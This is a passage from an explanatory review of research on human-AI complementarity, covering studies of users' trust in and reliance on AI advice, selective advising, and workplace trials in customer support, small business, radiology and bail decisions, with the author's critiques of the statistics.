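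Whether the 61% in experiment 1 is irrational depends on what people believed beforehand. A user who starts with the Beta(2, 2) belief from the earlier examples would expect the AI to be right only 25% of the time after four errors in a row. A regular chatbot user might start with something closer to Beta(20, 2), as if they had already seen about 20 good answers and two bad ones. After the same four errors, that user would still expect the AI to be right 77% of the time, and should follow it on a question they are unsure about.

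Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI usually started high. In experiment 4, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, when people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 50% of the time. Feedback about errors lowered people's reliance on the AI, but a perfect record raised it only a little.

Feedback taught people how accurate the AI had been overall, which is different from knowing when it is wrong. Everyone in experiment 3 started the last conversation with the right answer. Among those who received feedback, 79% kept it if the AI had always been wrong before, but only 33% kept it if the AI had always been right. Experience with a good AI had made people easier to mislead on the one question where it failed. Greater trust in a good AI might still raise average accuracy, since it rarely fails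 in ordinary use, but complementarity depends on the cases where the user is right and the AI is wrong.

People had some ability to recognise false arguments, mainly when they were already sure of a correct answer. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the AI's record had no bearing on whether its current answer was right. They estimated that true arguments were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when participants were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive at 50% confidence. Users are probably least sure about the questions they most want help with, so conversation may reveal an AI's errors least often on those questions.

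Users who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant to persuasion by the AI, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation. Those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly on their own but were no more resistant. This suggests that prior ability doesn't necessarily protect against overreliance, although expertise was only self-rated.

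Participants received no bonus for right answers, and an AI instructed to defend a falsehood may be more persuasive than one that makes an ordinary mistake. Five short conversations also provide little evidence about what people learn over months of use.

### What people infer from an AI's record

A user must also judge how well an AI will do on one kind of question from how well it did on another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 crowdworkers to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After every 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI systems whose real scores in each subject were similar to those of the people in the comparison.

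Kelly and colleagues found that participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more of the 12 questions right than they did, and another person to get only 0.8 more right. They also found that people expected an AI's performance to vary less between subjects than a person's.

People who expect an AI to be equally good at everything may draw the wrong conclusion from its record. In the earlier example, an AI got 9 of 10 routine cases and 4 of 10 unusual ones right. A user with 60% accuracy who kept separate counts learned to follow the AI only on routine cases and scored 75%. If the same user combines the counts from the same evidence, they will estimate the AI's accuracy at 62.5% on every case and follow it on both kinds. They will then score 65%, the same as the AI alone, and achieve no complementarity. A user with 64% accuracy who combines the counts will instead reject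 the AI's advice on every case and stay at 64%, although they could have scored 77% by following it on routine cases.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that people place more weight on an AI's record than on a person's. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 90% of last conversations if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI. People may assume that software behaves more consistently than a person, or the human advisers may have undermined their good records by explaining correct answers poorly.

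People can also learn too little from errors they have noticed. In experiment 3, when participants without feedback disagreed with the AI in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong, so they were evidently rejecting many of its false claims. Yet in the last conversation, those who had dealt with an AI that was always wrong trusted it no less than the others did. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

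Even people who reach that conclusion may not act on it. In experiment 1, participants who had seen the AI fail four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just adopted its answer to the last question. A survey of users' trust could therefore make them seem much more cautious than their decisions show.

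## Experiments that fit the assistance to the user

Because users differ, designers can try to adapt the assistance to them so that more of them achieve complementarity. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) provide some early evidence in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. They kept an AI's accuracy fixed and varied the kind of mistakes it made. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

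Each participant judged 20 practice videos and another 40 videos alone, then 80 with an AI's recommendation in view. The researchers used the last 40 of those 80 to measure performance with AI. Half the videos at each stage showed stalled vessels. The researchers simulated the AI, setting its mistakes in advance, and fixed its accuracy at 75%.

### Choosing which mistakes the AI makes

Inkpen and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their accuracy on the 40 unaided videos:

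| Group | Practice | Alone | With AI | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers (16) | 53% | 51% | 67% | −8 |
| Mid-performers (33) | 68% | 68% | 74% | −1 |
| High performers (9) | 83% | 88% | 88% | 0 |

The low performers had been close to guessing, and the AI helped them a great deal, but they would have done better to follow all its recommendations. They accepted 77% of its correct recommendations and 64% of its wrong ones. High performers accepted 91% of the correct recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones.

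Regression to the mean could exaggerate this pattern, because the same 40 videos determined both a participant's group and their starting score. The practice round gives a rough check. The low performers did almost as badly there, so most of their gain looks real. The high performers scored only 83% in practice, so they gained five points against that baseline, but with nine people and 20 practice videos each, it is hard to tell whether the AI helped them.

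The participants, especially the mid- and high performers, were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. One version of the AI had the opposite strength, and it seemed to suit the mid-performers best:

| Version of the AI | Flowing vessels it got right | Stalled vessels it got right | Mid-performers alone | Mid-performers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
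| Often misses stalls | 95% | 55% | 68% | 72% |
| Flags stalls too readily | 55% | 95% | 70% | 80% |

With the third version, mid-performers scored five points higher than the AI and ten points higher than they had unaided, so the group achieved complementarity. Inkpen and colleagues explain that this AI caught the stalls people tended to miss, and that most of its mistakes were false alarms about flowing vessels, which people were good at recognising.

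That explanation is incomplete. Suppose a mid-performer working alone recognises 80% of flowing vessels and 60% of stalled ones, with errors independent of the AI's. When the AI flags a stall and the user sees flow, the AI is right slightly more often than the user. So no rule that uses only the two answers can beat the AI's 75%. To reach 80%, users must also know when they are sure of their answer, or look more carefully after the AI disagrees. Nineteen participants said they followed the AI when they were unsure, and ten said they used it to check their answers or take a second look.

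The evidence for the third version is also weak. Only eight mid-performers used it. Their ten-point gain was statistically significant, and the four-point gains with the other versions were not, but the gains differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. Across all 58 participants, the three versions did not differ significantly.

If the benefit is real, it didn't depend on users working out what kind of mistakes the AI made. Most users thought the AI made as many errors on flowing vessels as on stalled ones, whichever version they had. That is encouraging for designers, because the previous experiments showed how badly people can misread an AI's record.

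The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the experiment did not test personalised assistance. A system that chose a version for each user would need to know that user's weaknesses, and 40 unaided videos may be too few to identify them. Participants on average recognised 75% of flowing vessels and 57% of stalled ones. With 20 videos of each kind, about one in ten people with exactly those accuracies would appear better at recognising stalls. A designer could instead give everyone the version that suits the typical user, which requires no individual data but would not suit anyone with the opposite weakness.

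### Explanations for different users

An AI's explanations are easier to adapt than its errors. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) used a geography-guessing task to test whether different people need different forms of explanation. They report that the effect of the form of explanation on complementarity depended on users' experience and on their openness, a personality trait that involves curiosity about new ideas. They suggest that tailoring explanations to such characteristics could increase complementarity.

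An interaction means that the difference in complementarity between two forms of explanation depends on the user, but the same form may still be best for everyone. Suppose written explanations produce complementarity of four points for beginners and two for experienced users, while pictures produce one point for both. The advantage of text is three points for beginners and one for experienced users, so there is an interaction, but everyone should get text. Tailoring improves on the best single form only if the ranking of the forms reverses for some users. To show that tailoring works, researchers would need to choose explanations for new participants based on their traits and compare the results with giving everyone the form that is best on average.

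Such tailoring might need little data, since a short questionnaire can measure openness and experience. Asking users which explanation they prefer would be simpler still, but they might prefer one that doesn't help them judge the AI. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), participants rated one kind of text explanation as more useful than a decision tree or a computer program. Its advantage over the program was smaller among people with more computing experience. But the ratings did not match how well participants could predict the AI's behaviour from the explanations.

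### Agreeing with users when they feel sure

An AI trained to be right on questions people answer badly may make more mistakes on the ones they answer well. If it contradicts users when they feel sure, they may stop listening to it when they need help. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Hasan Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) builds this problem into a model of the user. It distinguishes a "complementary" AI, trained to be right where people are unsure, from an "aligned" AI, trained simply to agree with people where they are sure.

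In the model, users always keep their own answer when their confidence is above some threshold. Below it, they follow the AI with probability r, the share of high-confidence cases on which the AI agrees with them. Their accuracy on low-confidence cases is therefore a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and their own, with weight r on the AI's.

Suppose a user feels sure about half of all cases and gets 90% of those right, but gets only 50% of the others right. Their accuracy alone is 70%. Three invented AI systems would have these effects:

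| AI | Agreement when user is sure (r) | AI's accuracy when user is unsure | User's overall accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 95% | 55% | 72.4% |
| Complementary | 60% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Switches between the two | 95% | 80% | 84.3% |

The user comes to trust the aligned AI, but its advice adds little when the user needs help. The complementary AI gives better advice, but the user ignores 40% of it. Switching between the two gives the user good advice and a reason to accept it.

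Ideally, the system would show the aligned model's answer whenever the user felt sure and the complementary model's answer otherwise, but it usually can't observe how sure the user feels. As a shortcut, Hasan Amin and colleagues have the system show the answer of whichever model is more confident. The aligned model's confidence is its estimated chance of matching the user's answer, and the complementary model's is its estimated chance of being right. If the first is 90% and the second 70%, the user sees the aligned model's answer.

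The researchers prove that this shortcut can come close to ideal switching, but the proof assumes much of what the shortcut has to get right: that the aligned model is always the more confident one when the user feels sure. It also assumes that both confidence estimates are nearly accurate.

They derive a minimum benefit from using two models instead of one, measured as a reduction in average loss:

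minimum benefit = (2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D² / 2

Here α is the user's accuracy when sure, and p is the share of cases on which they are sure. D measures how different the two specialised models are, and μ measures how quickly performance worsens as a model moves away from its best settings. The minimum is largest when users are sure about half of the cases and reliable on those cases. If they are sure about 90% of cases instead, the minimum falls by 64%. The formula applies to a simplified objective, and the researchers treat it only as a guide to the accuracy of real teams.

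They tested the approach on synthetic college applications and then on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. In a pilot study, people had given 4,644 labels to 500 of the photographs, and the researchers used this data to estimate human errors and confidence across the whole set. They then simulated users' initial answers based on these estimates, but used the model, not the pilot data, to determine whether each simulated user followed the AI's advice.

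| AI | AI alone | Simulated user with AI | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% | −0.7 |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% | −4.4 |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% | +4.9 |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% | +5.8 |
| Switching, with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% | −7.5 |

Simulated users scored 65.1% alone. They scored highest with the switching system, but that system scored 7.5 points higher alone than with them, so their improvement is augmentation. The complementary AI and the single model trained for team accuracy produced complementarity, but their teams were less accurate than the switching system's team.

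Trust may also explain less of the switching system's advantage than it appears to. The researchers stopped training the models early, at about human-level accuracy, so that people could still contribute. Combining two specialised models then raised the AI's own accuracy to 82.6%. A single AI trained to that level might have helped simulated users just as much, so a fairer comparison would match the systems' accuracy.

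Real users may not behave as the model assumes, either. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, people often gave up correct answers they had felt sure of when an AI with a good record contradicted them. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) describes trust as also changing with feedback and attempts to repair mistakes. An AI that repeated users' confident errors could lose their trust once they learned the right answers. Until then, its agreement might make overconfident users surer of themselves.

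The system also doesn't adapt to a particular person. It learns which photographs people in general find easy, so a dog breeder would get the complementary model on breeds they already know well. To account for the breeder's expertise, the system would need examples of their answers and confidence.

### Choosing when to give advice

The system can also stay silent when its advice is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) with 1,096 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of release before trial, for example by failing to appear in court. The correct answers came from real cases with known outcomes.

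Participants first made their own estimate. A program called an advising policy then determined whether they were shown an algorithm's estimate, after which they could revise their own. The policy's inputs were the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate. The researchers had trained it on 6,250 estimates by 250 earlier participants, labelling each by whether the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the outcome than the participant's.

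Noti and Chen scored the estimates in two ways. Error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise:

- linear score = 1 − error
- quadratic score = 1 − error²

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | Algorithm's quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | 0.805 |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 | 0.800 |
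| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.622 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.653 | 0.825 | 0.803 |

The learned policy made the right choice about 74% of the time and showed advice in 37% of cases. Its users did better than those who always saw advice, so withholding some advice improved augmentation. They achieved complementarity on the linear score, where they beat the algorithm's score of about 0.60, but not on the quadratic score, where they fell 0.02 short of the algorithm.

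The quadratic score is the better guide because it rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms. An estimate of 30% has an expected linear score of 0.58, but an estimate of 0% has a higher one, 0.70. The expected quadratic score is 0.79 for the 30% estimate and 0.70 for the 0% estimate. Around 30–33% of defendants broke the terms, so someone who answered 0% every time would get a linear score of about 0.67–0.70, higher than any group's score in the experiment. Beating the algorithm on the linear score is therefore weak evidence of complementarity.

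The last row of the table shows that better timing could produce complementarity on both scores. But the timing policy in that row used the actual outcomes to decide when to show advice, which no real system could do. Designers can treat the result as a target, but it doesn't show that they can reach it.

People also paid more attention to advice when they saw it less often. When the algorithm's estimate differed from theirs, participants adopted it exactly 74% of the time if the learned policy chose when to show it, compared with 31% if they always saw it. Better timing cannot explain most of this difference, because people who saw advice at random times adopted it 68% of the time. Within that random group, those who happened to see less advice were more likely to follow it.

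Constant advice also made people's first estimates more like the algorithm's. The algorithm never estimated 0%, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped doing so too. People without advice gave this estimate 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. With the learned policy, people still gave it 11.0% of the time. An AI that advises on every case could therefore erase some of the differences in judgement that make complementarity possible.

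Selective advice also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, users of the learned policy wrongly gave that label to 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms, compared with 38% for people who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A court that cared most about missed cases might prefer constant advice, despite its lower average scores.

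The learned policy needed no history of the person using it, which makes it easy to give to new users but limits how far it can adapt. If two people give the same first estimate for the same defendant, the policy treats them identically, even if one has usually been right about similar cases and the other usually wrong. Noti and Chen suggest improving the policy with each person's past behaviour and signs of their confidence. For risk estimates like these, little can be learned about a new user's accuracy from their first 50 answers until the outcomes of those cases are known.

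## Workplace trials and records of deployed systems

Workplace studies can show who gains from AI and who overrides it, but they can seldom show complementarity. For that, researchers need to know the right answers and test the AI without a person. They can do both in a laboratory, but usually can't do both in a workplace. For example, nobody knows how much profit a shop should have made last month, and a tool that drafts replies for support staff may never answer a customer by itself.

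Workplace trials and deployment records are better at ruling out complementarity than at establishing it. If someone does worse with AI than without it, there is no complementarity on that measure, however well the AI would do alone. A gain over working without AI shows only augmentation.

What researchers can measure depends on the setting:

| Setting | Score for people alone? | Score for AI alone? | Right answers? |
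|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Yes | No | Partly, from whether the problem went away |
| Business advice | Yes | No | No |
| Scans for blood clots | No | Verdicts on record, but no way to mark them | No |
| Bail decisions | No | Yes, by estimation | Only for released defendants |
| Breast screening | Yes, for pairs of radiologists | No | Partly, from cancers that appear later |

### Customer support

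*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. The AI, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during the chat, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

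About 1,600 agents received the tool, most of them between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Managers decided who got it and when, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each agent's change in performance with that of agents who did not yet have the tool. In a pilot, the company randomly gave access to about half of some 50 agents, and the results suggested a similar effect.

Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the AI, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The researchers had ranked agents by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. After two months in the job, new recruits with the AI performed as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

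Among the most skilled agents, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly, so the group showed no complementarity on those two measures.

Agents followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10% in productivity, while the fifth who followed the most gained about 25%. This fits the idea that the tool passed on the best agents' habits, although agents may also have followed it more because it suited their work. The most skilled agents followed more suggestions over time, as others did, even though the quality of their work had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that good agents may accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply themselves.

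Agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When it broke down, agents who had followed it closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had often ignored it did not. Breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy. If the effect is real, agents' performance before they had the AI is too low a baseline for judging complementarity, because they would now do better alone.

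Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by plotting productivity before and after the AI was introduced, and found that it rose at every skill level. Regression is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though a general improvement could mask a small regression among the best agents.

A more recent trial used random assignment throughout. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year at Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

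Agents with access identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. There was no significant change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The effect on ratings varied greatly with the ratings that agents had received before the trial:

| Agents by earlier rating | Effect of access on rating |
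|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Third fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | Not significant |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

These effects look too large. If we count the fourth group's effect as zero, the five effects average +0.16, nearly four times the effect for all agents. This may be partly because some groups supplied more of the data than others, but regression to the mean may also contribute. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so bad luck alone will have put some agents in the lowest group. Comparing agents with and without the AI within each group would remove this problem, unless the analysis assumed one common trend for all the groups.

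Some independent evidence supports the finding of a loss among the best agents. Their rate of repeat customer contacts was also 0.9 percentage points higher, and the researchers had not used that measure to form the groups.

Overreliance is an unlikely cause of that loss. The highest-rated agents used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated, and were more sceptical of it in a survey. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routine. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once. When the best agents used the AI, they spent an estimated 24% longer away from each chat before returning to it, although this estimate was only marginally significant. They also replied more slowly in the later stages, and more customers came back within ten minutes. If this account is right, an AI can harm a user who follows none of its bad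 advice. The earlier formulas would leave out this harm because they count only whether the user accepts or rejects good and bad advice.

### Business advice in Kenya

The pattern reversed in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a trial of AI advice with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, including farmers, restaurant owners and clothes sellers. The median participant was 26 and had been in business for a year. In 2023, 322 of them, chosen at random, got a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

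The researchers surveyed the entrepreneurs' revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times after it began. On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect. But the final paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that entrepreneurs who started below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who started above it may have done over 15% better.

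The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the weaker half's loss and 0.09 for the stronger half's gain. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because each half had its own control group.

Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. The weaker half were especially likely to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. The stronger half tended to choose changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new detergent for a car wash.

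### Why the results reversed

Otis and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how much the advice varies in quality. Suppose an owner carries out four suggestions from a list where half would raise profit by 5% and half would lower it by 5%. Picking three good ones and one bad one raises profit by about 10%, while picking one good one and three bad ones lowers it by about 10%. If every suggestion would raise profit by between 1% and 3%, even the worst four would raise it by about 4%.

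Customer support resembles the second list. The software company's AI had learned from successful chats about the same products, and it made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a problem. Agents could also see within minutes how a customer reacted. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received about two dozen suggestions each on average, from a general-purpose model that knew only what they told it about their business. A price cut might take weeks to affect profit, and other changes could easily hide its effect. Being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones therefore mattered more in Kenya, and the entrepreneurs who were already successful seem to have been better at it.

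The difference between the top performers in the two settings may have another cause. The software company's AI mostly repeated what the company's best agents already did, so it could add little to what they knew. GPT-4's information did not overlap as heavily with what a successful shopkeeper in Nairobi knew, and it could suggest things that no one nearby had tried.

These explanations are plausible, but the trials don't test them. The three trials differ in more than the task:

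| Trial | AI and period | Weakest group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software support | GPT-3, 2020–21 | +36% problems resolved per hour | No significant change in productivity, slightly lower quality |
| Taobao support | Qwen, early 2024 | +0.81 rating points | −0.28 rating points |
| Kenyan businesses | GPT-4, 2023 | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps 15% better |

"Weak" also means something different in each. An agent with poor ratings probably lacks skill, but a business with low profits may have a bad location or too little capital. The same price cut could do more damage to a business with thin margins, even if its owner judged the advice as well as anyone else. The researchers randomised access to the AI but not which suggestions people followed, so they cannot rule this out.

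An early abstract of the Kenyan study, posted by the SIE Workshop, attributed the losses to weaker entrepreneurs asking for help with harder tasks, but the final paper finds no such difference in their questions. A further trial could give some weaker owners only suggestions that a local expert had approved. If the losses came from choosing poorly among the AI's suggestions, this screening should prevent them. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests human coaches can help fill the gap in expertise.

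All three trials tested AI models that are now old. A newer model might give fewer harmful suggestions, which would make discernment less important, but the remaining harmful ones might also be more persuasive.

### Radiologists and blood clots

Hospital records can cover far more decisions than an experiment, and over a longer period. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) examined 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and 187 of the radiologists read 62,915 of the scans once the AI was in place. The AI marked each scan as showing a clot or not. If it found one, it displayed an orange alert and highlighted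 the suspicious area.

The radiologist and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. The AI alone reported a clot on 1.7%, and the radiologist alone on 1.6%. The average radiologist agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

The gap could arise even if radiologists never looked at the AI's output, because clots are uncommon. Suppose that 10% of patients have a clot, and that a radiologist and an AI each detect 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of healthy patients. Suppose also that their errors are independent. In 1,000 patients:

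- The AI flags 108, of whom 90 have a clot and 18 do not. The radiologist also reports a clot in about 81 of them, so they agree on 75% of flags.
- The AI clears 892, of whom 10 have a clot and 882 do not. The radiologist reports a clot in about 27 of them, so they agree on 97% of clear scans.

These invented figures give nearly the same agreement on clear scans as the hospital records, and a larger gap. The gap found in the hospital records is therefore weak evidence about whom radiologists trust. It also does not show that they changed their minds, because they had nearly always opened the scan before the alert appeared, and nobody recorded their first impression.

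Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. When the AI reported no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Two invented histories of 100 flags per year show why the records fit both accounts:

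| | Learning | Growing deference |
|---|---|---|
| Real clots among 100 flags | 88 | 72 |
| False alarms among 100 flags | 12 | 28 |
| Year 1: real clots rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Year 1: false alarms rejected | 10 | 26 |
| Year 2: real clots rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2: false alarms rejected | 11 | 11 |
| Radiologist's accuracy on flags, year 1 | 78% | 94% |
| Radiologist's accuracy on flags, year 2 | 98% | 82% |

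In both histories the radiologists reject 30 flags in the first year and 12 in the second. In one they become much more accurate, and in the other they accept 17 false alarms in the second year, many of which they would have caught earlier. Telling the two histories apart requires the right answers, which the hospital records do not contain. As in the X-ray experiment, specialists could supply a standard, here by rereading a random sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year without seeing the AI's verdict.

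Other changes could also have reduced the rejections. Hospitals joined the programme at different times, radiologists came and went, and the developer improved the interface. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

Patient death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced, but this does not settle the question. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on only 3.3% of scans, so even a substantial change in how well radiologists handled disagreements might not noticeably affect overall mortality.

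Follow-up scans are not much better evidence. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist and the AI both reported no clot on 54% of the second scans when only the radiologist had reported one on the first, and on 65% when only the AI had. Judging from the reported percentages, these figures are based on about 48 and 26 patients. The second scan is also a poor check on the first, because treatment can dissolve a clot and new clots can form. And doctors choose which patients to scan again, so these patients may differ from the rest.

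### How much the radiologists differed

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, even after five years, while others accepted nearly all of them. This difference is weaker evidence that reliance is a property of the user than it first appears, because a typical radiologist saw few flags. The median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about one scan in nine, so a typical radiologist would see about seven flags in a full year of work.

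If every radiologist had the same 13% chance of rejecting a flag, about 38% of those with seven flags would reject none, and about 5% would reject at least three, or 43% of their flags. Rejection rates would vary even more among radiologists with fewer flags. Chance could therefore produce much of the reported spread. To measure lasting differences, researchers could compare each radiologist's rejection rate in one half of their flagged scans with the rate in the other half, ideally among radiologists who read hundreds of scans a year.

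This problem affects comparisons between groups less. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men rejected 18.0% (p = 0.037). Years of experience and the number of scans read were not clearly related to agreement.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI's flags most often, in 91% of cases. Agreement was about 81% among those who inspected either 8% or 45% of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected few alerts bypassed the AI, while those who inspected many examined its evidence critically. If so, radiologists with identical rejection rates could have very different discernment. The records cannot confirm this either, because they do not show which group was right more often.

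### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant stays in jail until trial. In many American courts they see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will break the terms of release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ask whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it.

A court sees how defendants behave only if a judge releases them. This kind of selective feedback misled the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, but here it affects the researchers as well.

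Comparing judges can fill much of the gap when a court assigns cases more or less at random, because every judge then sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that strict judges release 80% of defendants with a medium risk score, and that 16% of all their defendants with that score are released and break the terms. For more lenient judges, the figures are 90% and 19%. If the trend continues in a straight line, 22% would break the terms if judges released everyone. Researchers can repeat the calculation for each risk score to estimate the outcomes nobody saw, though this assumes the line stays straight.

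They also need to compare the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, since any judge can reduce violations by detaining more people. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them break the terms. If the algorithm had released the 70 defendants with the lowest scores, an estimated 11 would have broken them. By that estimate, the judge's overrides led to three more violations, even though the same number of people were released.

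Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study as an example of people deciding worse with AI, which fits most of the judges but leaves out the 10% who did better.

This is some of the clearest field evidence that complementarity depends on the user. The judges had the same algorithm and comparable cases, so the system alone cannot explain why some judges' overrides helped and others' did harm. But chance could put some judges in the wrong group, so a court that wanted to give the best ones more freedom to override should first check their overrides on new cases.

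Even the successful judges may not have achieved complementarity. They met one of the two conditions, because their overrides beat the algorithm. To test the other, researchers would need to know how well the same judges decide without a risk score.

### Comparing whole workflows

A hospital may care less about complementarity than about whether a new workflow is better than its old one. MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, compared a new workflow with the standard one. In the standard workflow, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the new one, an AI helped decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

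*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) summarises the results of the mammography trial. In the first analysis, the new workflow detected cancer at a similar rate with 44.3% less reading work. If two radiologists each read the same 100 mammograms, they do 200 readings, whereas the new workflow would need about 111. In later follow-up, the new workflow detected a higher share of cancers without raising more false alarms. It also met the trial's standard for being no worse on interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

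These results are valuable to a health service, and random assignment makes them more convincing than hospital records. But as Heydari points out, a test of complementarity would also need scores for the AI alone and the radiologists alone under comparable conditions. Suppose the old workflow finds 70 of every 100 cancers and the new one finds 76, with equally few false alarms. The trial would give the same result whether the AI alone would find 72, in which case the new workflow beats it, or 80, in which case the radiologists are lowering its performance.

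The standard workflow is also an unusual baseline for "the person alone", because it combines two people's judgement. A single radiologist with AI could do worse than two colleagues but better than either the radiologist or the AI alone. The trial result could then count as a failure even though there was complementarity.

The comparison also cannot show where the improvement came from. The AI both directed radiologists' attention to particular mammograms and marked suspicious areas on them. The benefit might depend heavily on a radiologist's ability to judge the AI's advice if it came from the marks, but only a little if most of it came from sending a second reader to the riskiest cases. A trial could separate the two effects by using the AI only to assign readers in one group, and both to assign readers and to mark the images in another.

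## Repeated measurement as users and AI systems change

A single measurement cannot show whether complementarity lasts, because the user's ability, their reliance on the AI and the AI itself can all change afterwards. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind team measured performance on the same fact-checking task in three waves. Participants judged whether sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had established which were correct.

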